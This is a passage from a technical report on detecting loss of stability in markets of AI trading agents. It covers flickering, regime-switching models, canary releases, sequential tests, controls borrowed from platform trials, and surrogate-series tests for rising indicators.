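Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, simulated a lake that turns murky as phosphorus flows in. They raised the inflow over 2,000 time steps, 200 times with weak noise and 200 times with noise five times as strong. With strong noise, the lake began to flicker around step 800. Variance was already rising by then, but autocorrelation and skewness (the lopsidedness of the distribution) hardly changed until the flickering began, and then jumped. When they kept the inflow constant and increased only the noise, the lake still flickered and the indicators still rose, so you can't tell from these indicators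 whether a transition is approaching or the noise has increased.

The distribution of readings was more informative. If the noise doesn't depend on the state, the stability landscape V(x), in which each valley is a stable state, follows from how often the system visits each value:

V(x) = −(σ²/2) ln p(x)

where p(x) is the probability density. A second peak in a histogram of prices would thus suggest a second state. In the simulations this worked only once the lake was well inside the range where both states exist, and strong noise produced extra valleys that weren't real. Dakos and colleagues also knew in advance that there were two states to find.

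The best-known real case is Lake Erhai in China, where sediments suggest flickering before the lake turned murky. Dakos and colleagues report that skewness fell there, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report in their review that it rose, so skewness is an unreliable basis for an alarm.

A longer record comes from the drying of the Sahara, which Morr and Boers studied for signs of slowing. In *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, Trauth, Asrat and colleagues (2024) analysed lake sediments from southern Ethiopia and found at least 14 droughts, each lasting 20 to 80 years and spaced about 160 years apart, along with seven very wet episodes late in the transition. A similar pattern accompanied a transition some 379,000 years ago, so it wasn't a one-time coincidence. The value of this flickering as a warning is less clear, because the transition took about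 1,000 years and much of the flickering happened during it. Trauth and colleagues find it difficult to say where the tipping point was.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a neural network to recognise flickering. They tested it on six simulated systems, with 300 runs of flickering and 300 in which only the noise rose for a while. In most of the systems, variance could not tell the two apart better than guessing, while the network did much better in all six. On real data, the network detected flickering in three records but missed it in two others, both of dormice about to hibernate. The training series had 5,000 to 10,000 readings, and collecting 5,000 hourly readings would take almost seven months.

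A Markov-switching model with one regime per state gives a simpler measure. As the old state weakens, the transition matrix should show a higher chance of leaving it and longer visits to the other state.

### A regime that nobody has seen

The main objection is that a regime has to recur before anyone can learn its parameters, and a new model version may create one that has never occurred. The filter can't detect a new regime by itself, because its probabilities always add up to 1 across the regimes it already includes. If an update raises φ to 0.97 and the filter includes only regimes with φ of 0.6 and 0.9, it will assign increasing probability to the familiar stressed regime, where φ is 0.9.

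Regimes are easier to detect when they switch often. In the simulations in *Identification-robust moment-based tests for Markov-switching in autoregressive models* (2017), tests for switching became more powerful as the average stay in a regime shortened from ten steps to two. Model versions are the opposite case, because a retired version normally never returns. Periods of calm and stress caused by outside news can recur under every version, though φ may differ each time.

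There are three replies, each with a price in data.

**The model can add regimes.** Hamilton describes a model by Siddhartha Chib in which the system never returns to an old regime, and each break starts a new one whose parameters are probably close to those of the previous regime. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) instead repeatedly selects the number of regimes that best predicts the next observation. In both approaches, a new regime needs enough readings of its own before its φ can be estimated reliably.

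**Pooling across versions.** A later extension of Chib's model uses the size and duration of past breaks to estimate what the next regime will probably look like. Suppose φ under stress averaged 0.80 across earlier versions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the first 50 stressed readings of a new version give 0.90 with a standard error of 0.06. Weighting the two by their precision gives 0.84 with a standard error of 0.04. This estimate is steadier, but if the new version really is worse than its predecessors, it understates the danger. Estimating the standard deviation of 0.05 reliably also takes a good number of earlier versions. Information can also be shared across versions that run side by side. *The impact of Climate on Economic and Financial Cycles* (2020) does this for countries, making each country's chance of switching depend on the state of the others and on a common financial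 cycle.

The monitor should have an **"unknown" state**. The total in step 4 of the filter measures how well all known regimes together predicted the reading. If it stays unusually low, the monitor should report that no known regime fits the market. This catches a violent change within hours but not a quiet loss of stability. Even a test given the new φ in advance needs about 220 hours (nine days) to tell 0.97 from 0.9 at one false alarm every 14 months, according to the delay formula for change detection. That is slightly longer than the average time between model changes.

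The "unknown" state seems the most useful of the three for an agent market, because it at least stops the monitor from reporting a familiar regime when the market isn't in one.

### How many regimes?

A model with K regimes has K(K − 1) transition probabilities to estimate, which means two for two regimes and 12 for four. Adding a regime always improves the fit, and the standard likelihood-ratio test isn't valid for checking whether the improvement is real. If the extra regime doesn't exist, its transition probabilities have no true values, so the test statistic doesn't follow its usual distribution.

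Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, derive the correct distribution of the test statistic and show that simulating data from the model with fewer regimes gives valid thresholds. The R package *MSTest* (2024) offers simulation-based tests like this. Kasahara and Shimotsu also show that, with Gaussian noise, the smallest detectable difference between regimes can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/8), where n is the number of observations. Halving that difference can therefore take 256 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for an ordinary estimate.

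Most analysts choose the number of regimes with an information criterion, such as Akaike's (AIC). *Are Information criteria good enough* (2023) tested another criterion, BIC, on simulated series with three regimes that were far apart, using the right kind of model. BIC selected all three regimes in 49% of series with 250 observations and 96% of those with 500. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) simulated seven situations in which the model was slightly wrong, and there BIC and the more lenient AIC mostly selected too many regimes. A stricter criterion, ICL, did very well in the 2017 study but selected only two of the three regimes in every series in the 2023 study. No criterion is reliable in every situation, so an operator should fit models with different numbers of regimes and check whether the conclusion about stability depends on the choice.

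*Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) explains that extra regimes appear because they make up for structure the model lacks. A gradual trend is one such structure. A change detector cuts the earlier 3,000-hour rise in φ from 0.6 to 0.9 into steps, and a two-regime model will similarly tend to fit values near 0.675 and 0.825 with one switch in the middle. The monitor would then report that the market has been in a steady second regime for two months, even though it is still losing stability.

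Such a false regime usually has only one visit, so an operator shouldn't treat a regime as recurring until the market has left it and come back several times. Another check is to estimate φ separately for the early and late parts of each regime, since a real regime should show no trend inside it. The operator can also fit a smooth transition, one of the alternatives that Hamilton describes. With time t as the variable that drives the change, φ moves from its old to its new value with weight

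1/(1 + exp(−γ(t − c)))

where c is the midpoint and γ the speed. The middle 80% of the change takes about 4.4/γ hours. A fit of a few hours points to a switch, and one of many weeks points to a trend. With few readings around the midpoint the data may fit both, and the operator should then plan for the trend.

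## Comparing against a control that runs at the same time

Regimes, like the other baselines so far, come from the market's past, which a new model version can make obsolete overnight. Companies that release software many times a day have the same problem, and they mostly avoid it by running the old version alongside the new one. News, busy evenings and outages then affect both versions, and the companies look only at the difference between them.

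### How a canary release works

A canary is a small share of traffic that gets a new version before everyone else does. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe how a tool that Google and Netflix developed together evaluates one:

1. Send a small share of live traffic, for example 1%, to servers with the new version.
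2. Start the same number of fresh servers with the old version, typically three of each. Leave the main production servers alone.
3. Collect the same metrics from both groups over the same period, such as error rates and response times, and test each metric for a difference.
4. Combine the results into a score from 0 to 100. A high score lets the release continue, a low one triggers a rollback, and one in between can go to a person for a decision.

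Kayenta works inside Spinnaker, a tool for managing releases. As a starting point, Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests three one-hour comparisons, with at least 50 data points per metric. The release fails as soon as a score drops below 75, and the last score must be at least 95.

The old version has to be freshly started because a server that has run for weeks differs from a new one in more than its software. For example, it has had time to store frequent answers in its cache. Suppose a server takes 200 milliseconds per request once its cache is full, but 300 in its first hour. Even if the two versions were identical, the canary would look 50% slower than production during that hour, but it would match a fresh copy of the old version.

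Agents have start-up effects too, so the control should be agents on the old model with equally empty memories and the same holdings. The groups should also be the same size, because the φ of an average depends on the number of agents. But a short trial with two fresh groups can't reveal faults that take weeks to develop, such as a gradual build-up of risky positions.

Each metric must be computed separately for each version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1% and the problem may go unnoticed. The averaging period must also be no longer than the canary's run. If a canary runs for 30 minutes, a count of errors over the past hour includes errors from before it started.

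The choice of metric also matters. Netflix's *The Data Canary* (2026) reports that when the company tested new versions of its catalogue data, the number of attempts to start a video was a more reliable signal than response times or error rates. Corrupted data may prevent customers from finding anything to watch without causing software errors. Similarly, an agent can place valid orders on time and still trade badly.

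Google considers before-and-after comparison risky, because time itself is one of the biggest sources of change in the metrics. A release on a Monday, for instance, would end up compared with a weekend. (Analysis at known release dates tries to model such influences, whereas a simultaneous control shares them.)

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. It also learns what is normal from earlier releases, so if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, it eventually classifies the dangerous behavior as normal. A stability monitor that updates its own baseline could come to classify instability as normal in the same way.

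Companies that use canaries are convinced they help. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovič and Beyer believe their system has prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they found its effect very hard to measure. They considered ignoring some of its warnings as an experiment, but decided that even this would not give a clear answer.

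### How much traffic the comparison needs

To distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂, each group, or arm, needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For error rates of 3% and 2%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196)/0.0001 ≈ 3,800

A website that receives 1,000 requests a second collects a sample of about 3,800 from 1% of its traffic in a little over six minutes. A market with 1,000 agents that each place ten orders a day needs 38 days to collect the same number from 1% of its orders, and in the turnover example the models would change four or five times in that period.

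Even 38 days may be too optimistic, because the orders aren't independent. An agent should stay in one arm for the whole trial, or its experience with the new version would affect what it does under the old one. (Netflix also keeps each user in one arm, to prevent contamination from other concurrent experiments.) But then all the canary's data come from ten agents. If any two orders from the same agent have a correlation of 0.05, the ten agents never provide more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent orders, however long the trial lasts. Getting the equivalent of 3,800 would take at least 190 agents per arm, or 19% of the market, which is too many for a small trial.

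### Looking early without extra false alarms

The 5% false alarm rate applies only if the analyst runs the test once. In practice, people check the results repeatedly and stop when they see a significant difference, which raises the rate. It is about 8% with two evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, saw developers at Netflix do this. The paper reports a simulation of 100 trials in which the two versions were identical and each test was run after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the trials. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, raised none.

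The sequential test estimates, for every value x, what share of observations lies at or below x, and puts a margin of error around the whole curve. It raises an alarm when the curves of the two arms, including their margins, no longer overlap somewhere. For a single check of n observations with error probability α, the margin is

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

For a margin that holds at every sample size at once, the test uses

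0.85 √( [ln(ln(en)) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n )

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, the margins are 4.3 and 8.7 percentage points, so the sequential test needs about four times as much data for the same precision. In return, it can stop as soon as a large fault shows up. At Netflix it detected a drop in successful video starts after 11 seconds and longer loading times after 65 seconds, when the existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Because it compares whole distributions, it can also detect a version that has the same average loading time but more very slow starts.

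*Always Valid Inference* (2015) defined p-values that remain valid no matter when the user stops the trial. These methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm during it. CUSUM instead controls the average time between false alarms, which suits a monitor that never stops.

When a trial has a fixed end date, a group sequential design, which plans a limited number of checks, wastes less data. Perini, Garrard and colleagues developed one at Meta, described in *Let Them Peek* (2026). From day 5, they calculate the probability that the final result will be a success every day, and stop the trial if it is very high or very low. On about 2,000 real experiments, this shortened the average trial from 14 days to 8, with a target false positive rate of 10%.

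Their design also corrects for autocorrelation, because the same users appear in the data day after day. If Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between days i and j, then t days of data carry as much information as

t² / Σ Rᵢⱼ

independent days. With a daily autocorrelation of 0.5 that halves with each further day, two weeks count as only about five independent days. Lindon and colleagues' test assumes independent observations, so a monitor that feeds it hourly prices or orders would need a similar correction.

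The guarantees hold only if people obey the stopping rule. If a trial's owner keeps collecting data after the trial should have ended as a failure, the new version gets extra chances to look successful by luck. Perini and colleagues therefore suggest having software end the trial automatically.

### Concurrent and earlier controls in medicine

An operator with a small canary might want to add last month's data from the old version to the control. Medical researchers face the same choice in platform trials, where several treatments share one control group and new treatments join over time. Concurrent controls are patients who entered the control group while the new treatment was in the trial, and non-concurrent controls are those who entered earlier.

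Suppose patients in the control group improve by 50 points on average in the first year and by 60 in the second, because ordinary care improves. Drug B joins the trial in the second year and has no effect, so its patients also improve by 60 points on average. If drug B is compared with equal numbers of controls from each year, the controls' average is 55, and the drug seems to add 5 points.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, examine a correction that uses drug A, which was in the trial in both years. If drug A's patients improved by 55 points and then by 65, the time trend is 10 points. The estimate for the second-year controls is then

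0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × [50 + (65 − 55)] = 60

which correctly shows no effect of drug B. The weight of 0.25 applies when the control and drug A groups are the same size in both years. Including the earlier patients reduces the variance of the control estimate by a quarter. With equal numbers of controls and drug A patients within each year, even unlimited earlier data could not reduce it by more than half.

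The correction assumes that the trend is the same in every group. If drug A's patients had improved by 55 points in both years, the control estimate would be 57.5 and drug B would seem to add 2.5 points. In *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025) compare newer corrections, including smooth curves. When trends change suddenly, they prefer to estimate a separate level for each period, with a new period starting whenever a treatment joins or leaves the trial, but this also requires the same trend in every group.

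That assumption is doubtful for agents, since different models may react to the same market event in opposite ways. An operator can use earlier data to make a concurrent comparison more precise, but shouldn't replace the comparison with it.

### The control trades in the same market

Canary analysis works best when the two arms don't affect each other. Statisticians call the effect of one arm on the other interference. Google gives the example of a canary whose response changes the content of a customer's next request. If that request goes to the control, the control behaves differently too. In a market, interference is unavoidable because agents in both arms react to the same price and help to move it.

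Suppose λ is 0.5 per hour with the old version alone and would be 0.1 with the new one alone. If half the trading volume moves to the new version and the effects add up, λ falls to 0.3 and the return time rises from 2 to 3.3 hours. Both arms share one price, so its return time, variance and autocorrelation are the same for the canary and its control, whatever the new version's share of volume. The operator can still compare how strongly each arm's orders push the price back, but this misses any effect that arises only when many agents on the new version react to one another.

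Interference can also reverse a result. If a new version makes money by trading ahead of the old one, it looks better partly because it harms the control, and that part of its advantage disappears once every agent runs the new version. If the new version disturbs the price and both arms lose equally, the comparison shows no harm. Google therefore recommends checking absolute limits as well as differences between the arms.

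### Errors that many agents share

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the September 2026 study of simulated markets, describes the mechanism that a small canary is most likely to miss. It splits each agent's order into a part that corrects the price and a remainder. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ the average correlation between agents. By the earlier formula for the average of correlated agents, the variance of the average remainder can't fall below ρσ², however many agents trade.

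In a test of seven language models in 64 trading scenarios, a single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remainders.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against relying on several providers for diversity, because it comes from 21 pairs of models and each model appears in six of them. The remainders also aren't all errors, since the scenarios varied price trends and analysts' views as well, and two models may sensibly react to these in the same way.

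The effect on a canary can be calculated for an imaginary market of 1,000 equal agents. Suppose agents on the old version make independent errors, while any two agents on the new version have a correlation of 0.5:

| Share on the new version | Variance of the average error, relative to the old version alone |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.045 |
| 5% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 100% | 500 |

The shared part grows with the square of the share. At a 1% share, detecting the extra 4.5% would take about 8,000 independent readings before the release and another 8,000 after it, or almost a year of hourly data on each side. The example exaggerates the contrast, because agents on the old version would share errors too.

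The study then tested the effect of shared false information. In every round, all agents read eight comments claiming that the displayed value of the good was 25% to 30% too high. Each of three models traded alongside random traders. The share of language-model agents ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, with three runs per setting. The average distance between price and true value rose steeply with that share. At 100%, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The proportion of orders that moved the price in the right direction was 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

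With neutral comments, all three models always traded in the right direction, and prices were more accurate than with random traders alone at every share of language-model agents. The harm therefore came from many agents believing the same false story, not from the shared model alone. A canary run during a week of ordinary news would have shown an improvement. During the false story, the operator could have seen individual canary agents trade in the wrong direction, but hardly any effect on the price. The small price effect is an extrapolation, because the lowest share of language-model agents in the experiment was 20%.

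### Partial remedies

The operator can divide the market into clusters that don't trade with each other, such as different goods or regions, and switch some of them completely to the new version. Each cluster has its own price and λ. With one cluster per arm, detecting a halving of λ from 0.5 takes 96 hours, and both arms collect their data at the same time.

This comparison assumes that the clusters are similar and have little effect on each other, for example through agents that trade in several of them. If their normal recovery rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 per hour and there are four clusters per arm, the difference between arms has a standard error of 0.07 even with unlimited data from each cluster. A drop in λ of 0.1 per hour would be only 1.4 standard errors. Measuring every cluster before the switch removes lasting differences between them, but the comparison then assumes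 that the clusters share the same trend, as in the platform trials.

A simultaneous control also doesn't remove every effect of an outside change. Suppose φ is 0.5 in the old clusters and 0.75 in the new ones, and news shifts the normal price in all of them by two standard deviations in the middle of the window. The estimates of φ become 0.75 and 0.875. The control prevents a false alarm, but the measured difference is only half the real one, so the operator still has to remove the shift from the data before estimating φ.

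**Alternating time blocks.** If the market can't be divided, all its agents can switch between versions in randomly ordered blocks of time. This assumes that the effects of one version fade soon after the switch. When the return time rises from two to four hours, the operator might discard the first 20 hours of each two-day block, leaving 28. Each version then needs four blocks to reach 96 usable hours, so the full test takes 16 days. Other model changes during the test will fall in either version's blocks at random, which adds noise but no systematic bias.

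Holdings and memories can last much longer than a price deviation, so 20 hours may not be enough. The design also exposes the whole market to the new version, so a single block could cause a collapse if that version is unstable.

**Staged shares.** Google recommends starting with a small canary, looking first for clear signs of trouble such as crashes, and widening the canary as confidence grows. To assess stability, the operator could also measure λ at each stage and extrapolate. Suppose λ is 0.5 with the old version and would be −0.1 with the new one. At a 25% share λ is 0.35, and a straight line through the measurements at 0% and 25% correctly predicts −0.1 at full share. But with 200 hours of data per stage, that prediction has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so the data would also be compatible with no harm.

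The effect may not be linear either. On the simulated ring road, traffic broke down abruptly as the language model's share of the cars grew. Each stage is also a before-and-after comparison for the market as a whole, because the two arms still share one price.

A simulated market can run many times, entirely on the new version. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran simulated markets in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Their agents chose from 48 unfamiliar songs and recommended the ones they liked. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one world of 1,440 agents who did not see each other's recommendations, and 16 worlds of 720 agents who saw how many each song had received.

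When agents chose independently, two random halves of the population gave almost the same results. When agents saw the counts, favourites differed much more between parallel worlds with the same model and songs, and this held for all 13 models. Tests of agents in isolation would have missed this effect. In the worlds that also ranked songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did.

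A simulation relies on its agents and news resembling the real ones, and it can reveal only the problems its designers provoke. The market study found the harmful behaviour because the researchers included false comments. A variant that needs fewer resources copies live data to the new version and discards its responses. An operator could use it to see what orders the new agents would place at real prices, but those orders never move the price, so the test leaves out interactions.

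### Who can run the comparison

A brokerage can randomly assign its customers' agents to one of two versions, and a model provider can do the same with requests. But the provider usually doesn't see the market, and the brokerage doesn't control other firms' agents. A market operator that runs several separate venues is in the best position to compare stability, if it can require or persuade agents to use a particular version.

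The control also depends on the provider. If the provider silently updates the old model during the trial, the control changes, so the operator should run the endpoint tests on both arms. Once the provider retires the old model, the operator can't start a fresh copy of it.

Separate canaries also don't test the ecosystem as a whole. If 50 operators each try the same new model on 1% of their agents, find no problem and adopt it, the model's share of the market goes from 1% to 100% without anyone testing the shares in between. The operators could agree to switch one after another, which would leave time to notice trouble. But as long as their agents trade at the same prices, the operators that wait aren't an independent control. There is no second copy of the whole ecosystem, so its stability can be compared only with its own past or with a simulation.

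## Testing whether a rising indicator is more than chance

For the market as a whole, an operator has only one record from which to judge a rise in φ. The usual test measures the rise with Kendall's τ and estimates how often a market that isn't losing stability would produce a τ at least as high. This estimate depends on the null model, which describes how such a market behaves. A popular shortcut skips simulating the null model and produces far too many false alarms.

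### How one shock becomes a trend

For n independent values, τ roughly follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The Mann-Kendall test turns Kendall's τ into a p-value using a formula that assumes the values are independent. But neighbouring values of a rolling indicator are far from independent, because their windows overlap. With 100 readings and the customary window of half the record, there are 51 windows, and each shares 49 of its 50 readings with the next.

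Suppose the market is steady and one large shock arrives at reading 75. The shock enters the 26th window and remains in every later window until the record ends, so the variance jumps and stays high. If nothing else moves the indicator, 650 of the 1,275 pairs of windows show a rise and none shows a fall, so τ is 0.51. For 51 independent values, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the test would indicate a trend, with τ more than five standard deviations from zero.

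When the window is half the length of the record, a shock in the first half makes the indicator fall, because the shock is already in the first window and can only drop out. With a short window, most shocks enter and later leave, so the rise and fall largely cancel. Half-length windows are so misleading because the record contains only two that don't overlap, and if the indicator's values in those two are independent, the second will be higher half the time by chance.

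### False alarms in steady systems

Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, measured how often these tests raise false alarms. They simulated systems that stayed at a fixed distance from a tipping point, with 100 readings per series, and applied the Mann-Kendall test and two modified versions that widen the bell curve to allow for autocorrelation. At a nominal 5% level and with a window half the length of the series, the false alarm rate was above 50%.

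The tests were two-sided, so they also counted falling indicators. A monitor reacts to rises, which by symmetry would be about half of the false alarms. The false alarm rate for rises would still be more than 25%, where the operator expects 2.5%.

The rate depended mainly on the window's share of the record, while the type of bifurcation and the choice between variance and autocorrelation made little difference. The rate exceeded 5% even when the window covered only a twentieth of the record. With large windows, the distribution of τ has two peaks, one for rises and one for falls, so widening a bell curve can't reproduce it.

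Moving the window forward in larger steps reduces the overlap between windows. Gamot and colleagues tried steps of 2% and 5% of the record, and the false alarm rate fell but remained well above 5%. Larger steps also leave fewer values to test. A window half the length of the record, moved in steps of 5%, gives only 11.

### Why an earlier guide recommended the test

Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020) recommend one of the modified tests in *Practical guide of using Kendall’s τ*. They simulated 200 series from a model of a harvested population, and the modified bell curve came much closer to the real distribution of τ than the original did. The test is also fast because it needs only one series and no simulation.

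Chen and colleagues checked the test using windows of 100 readings on records of 12,000, or 0.8% of each record. This is close to the test's best case, since Gamot and colleagues expect the false alarm rate to approach 5% as the window's share of the record goes to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the modified curve was closer to the truth than the original, while Gamot and colleagues counted how often the test was wrong, which is what an operator needs to know. Gamot and colleagues add that the bell curve visibly fails to fit in some figures in the 2022 version of the guide.

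According to both papers, the same τ can differ greatly in significance. In the guide's simulations, a τ at the 90th percentile for a window of 5% of the record was only at the 60th percentile for a window of half the record. An operator with a year of hourly data and 200-hour windows uses 2.3% of the record per window. This is below the smallest share that Gamot and colleagues tested, so simulating the distribution of τ is safer than assuming that the shortcut works.

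### Surrogate series

A surrogate series is artificial data with no loss of stability that otherwise resembles the real record. The test works as follows:

1. Detrend the real record, calculate the indicator and find its τ.
2. Choose a null model and generate, for example, 999 surrogate series with the same length, sampling interval and gaps as the record.
3. Apply exactly the same analysis to each surrogate, including the detrending and the overlapping windows.
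4. Count the surrogates whose τ is at least as high as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(999 + 1).

If 30 surrogates reach the real τ, the p-value is 3.1%. Overlap no longer causes false alarms, because the surrogates have the same overlap. The remaining question is how to generate them:

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fit an autoregressive model and simulate from it | The autocorrelation that the model can describe, and the variance | Extreme shocks, unless the simulation resamples them from the data |
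| Shuffle the phases: split the series into waves and shift each by a random amount | The strength of every wave, and so the autocorrelation at all lags | Bursts, lopsidedness and extreme values |
| Block bootstrap: join randomly chosen stretches of the record | The range of values, and the dependence within each stretch | Dependence across the joins |
| Shuffle single readings | The range of values | All autocorrelation |

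Du Plessis and colleagues warn that shuffling phases can be a poor way to make surrogates for a record with gaps, where a second-order autoregressive model may work better. Phase shuffling is also a poor choice after a model update. A step in the price consists mostly of slow waves, and shuffling their phases spreads the change over the whole record, so the surrogates wander up and down instead of jumping once.

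Gamot and colleagues also mention methods that don't use τ, such as comparing models with a constant φ to models with a drifting φ, but the conclusion then depends on the form of the models.

### What rejecting a steady market proves

A low p-value shows that the null model is unlikely to have produced the data. It doesn't show that a tipping point is near, because the null model represents a steady market, and a market can be unsteady without approaching a tipping point.

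Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, showed that indicators can rise even when no tipping point is possible. They took 12 simple trends that cannot lead to a tipping point, such as straight-line growth and logarithmic decay, and added noise that was either constant or proportional to the level. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation both rose clearly.

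With constant noise, the false signals appeared for exactly the seven trends that became steeper over the record. With quadratic growth, the trend is almost flat in the first window but rises by nearly ten standard deviations of the noise in the last. That rise alone lifts the measured autocorrelation from about zero to 0.89.

Every detrending method removed all of the false signals, while rescaling the data removed none. Detrending the record of global surface temperature also removed a rise in both indicators. This doesn't prove that the rise was a false signal, since detrending can also remove real slow fluctuations. Jäger and Füllsack don't establish how often detrending hides a real warning.

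### A null model with turnover

Gamot and colleagues point out that researchers want to reject the hypothesis that no bifurcation is coming, but usually test the narrower one that conditions are fixed. In a market with frequent updates, the narrower hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone looks at the data. An operator therefore needs surrogates that contain updates and changes of membership but no approach to a tipping point. One way to build them is:

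1. Cut the real record at every logged release and at every further break that a change detector finds.
2. Estimate the price level, the shock variance and φ in each segment, and correct φ for the bias of short records.
3. Simulate a series with the same segments, levels and shock variances. Hold φ constant within each segment, but assign the estimated values of φ to the segments in random order.
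4. Search the simulated series for breaks just as in step 1, and calculate the trend in φ across the segments it finds.
5. Repeat many times and compare the real trend with the simulated ones.

The random order in step 3 is essential because, if every segment kept its own φ, the surrogates would reproduce the rise and the test could never reject the null. With random order, an update can still make recovery faster or slower, but the changes have no overall direction. The estimates of φ include sampling error and the simulation adds more, so it is best to move the estimates part of the way towards their average before simulating. Otherwise the test will miss too many real declines.

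This test needs at least four segments to produce a result at the 5% level. Three segments can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect rise has a one-in-six probability of occurring by chance. With four segments, that probability falls to one in 24, or 4.2%.

Changes of membership require one more step. The operator can simulate each group of agents with fixed behaviour and combine the groups in the proportions that the log records. Each addition to the null model changes what a significant result means:

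| The null model includes | A significant rise then suggests |
|---|---|
| A steady market | Something changed, perhaps only the price level |
| Steps in level and shock variance | Recovery slowed, either gradually or at an update |
| Jumps in φ in random order | φ rises more consistently than unrelated updates would make it |
| The logged mix of agents | The agents' behaviour is changing, not only the mix |

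Adding detail to the null model can hide a real loss of stability. If bargain hunters leave and the market becomes less stable as a result, a null model that uses the logged mix of agents already includes that loss, so the test will show nothing unusual. The operator should therefore also compare λ with a fixed minimum, whatever the p-value.

Even the third null model can't distinguish a gradual decline from a run of versions that each recover more slowly than the last, because φ rises from version to version in both cases. Only a rise in φ within versions could distinguish them, and that is very hard to detect. In the earlier example of ten segments, the slope of φ across all segments is about 4 standard errors above zero, but a slope estimated only from changes within segments would be about 0.4 standard errors above zero.

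### Many goods and several indicators

An operator who monitors 100 goods at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms each time. Dividing the 5% by 100 solves this, but an alarm for any good then requires a p-value of 0.05% or less, which is only possible with at least 1,999 surrogates.

Goods in the same market tend to move together, so this correction is too strict. A better approach is to simulate all the goods jointly, with the same releases on the same dates, and choose a threshold that the highest τ among them exceeds in only 5% of simulations. If the monitor repeats the test every hour, the highest τ must be taken across all the hours as well as all the goods. Joint simulation also prevents counting 40 goods with rising indicators as 40 confirmations when one update affected them all.

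Agreement between indicators can be equally misleading. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, compared a recovery rate calculated from autocorrelation with one calculated from variance and the estimated size of the shocks. They prove that in a record without gaps, the difference between the two depends almost entirely on the first reading. The two rates will therefore nearly agree in a long record even if the model behind them is wrong. (The raw variance does carry extra information.)

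Disagreement may also come from missing readings or outliers. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, removing 1% of readings noticeably weakened the agreement, because one missing reading removes two pairs from the autocorrelation but only one value from the variance. Outliers made the autocorrelation too low, so recovery looked faster than it was. Surrogates for a market with failed calls or trading halts should contain the same gaps.

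### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Much of the evidence for early warning signals comes from records that end in a known collapse. Such records can show how often a warning precedes a collapse, but not how often the same warning appears when no collapse follows. Du Plessis and colleagues note that choosing cases this way makes a method look better than it is.

Studying only markets that collapsed can create a false warning signal. If thousands of equally stable markets run for long enough, a few will collapse through an unlucky run of shocks. Their prices must first drift far from normal, and a long drift raises both variance and autocorrelation. An analyst might therefore find a warning in these markets even though λ never changed. A fair test also includes markets that survived, chosen by the same rules and with records of similar length.

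### Forecasts with a deadline

A prediction that the market will eventually tip can never be proved wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore score only predictions with a fixed horizon, such as "the market will tip within 30 days". The monitor extrapolates its stability estimate to the end of the horizon and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

Near a fold bifurcation, λ² falls linearly if conditions change steadily. Suppose λ drops from 0.5 per hour to 0.4 per hour over 30 days, so that λ² drops from 0.25 to 0.16, or by 0.003 a day. At that rate, λ² would be 0.07 after 30 more days and below zero after 60. With a threshold of zero, the monitor therefore predicts tipping within 60 days but not within 30.

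The extrapolation depends on the type of bifurcation. In the imaginary market, λ = c − m, so λ itself falls linearly if m grows steadily. It would then reach zero after 120 days, not the 53 days that the fold implies. Du Plessis and colleagues add that the forcing may speed up or reverse, or that a different part of the system may become the least stable.

After many predictions, the operator can calculate the sensitivity, which is the share of tipping events that had an alarm, and the specificity, which is the share of uneventful periods without one. A lower alarm threshold raises the specificity and reduces the sensitivity. Two measures combine them:

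- **Informedness** is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.
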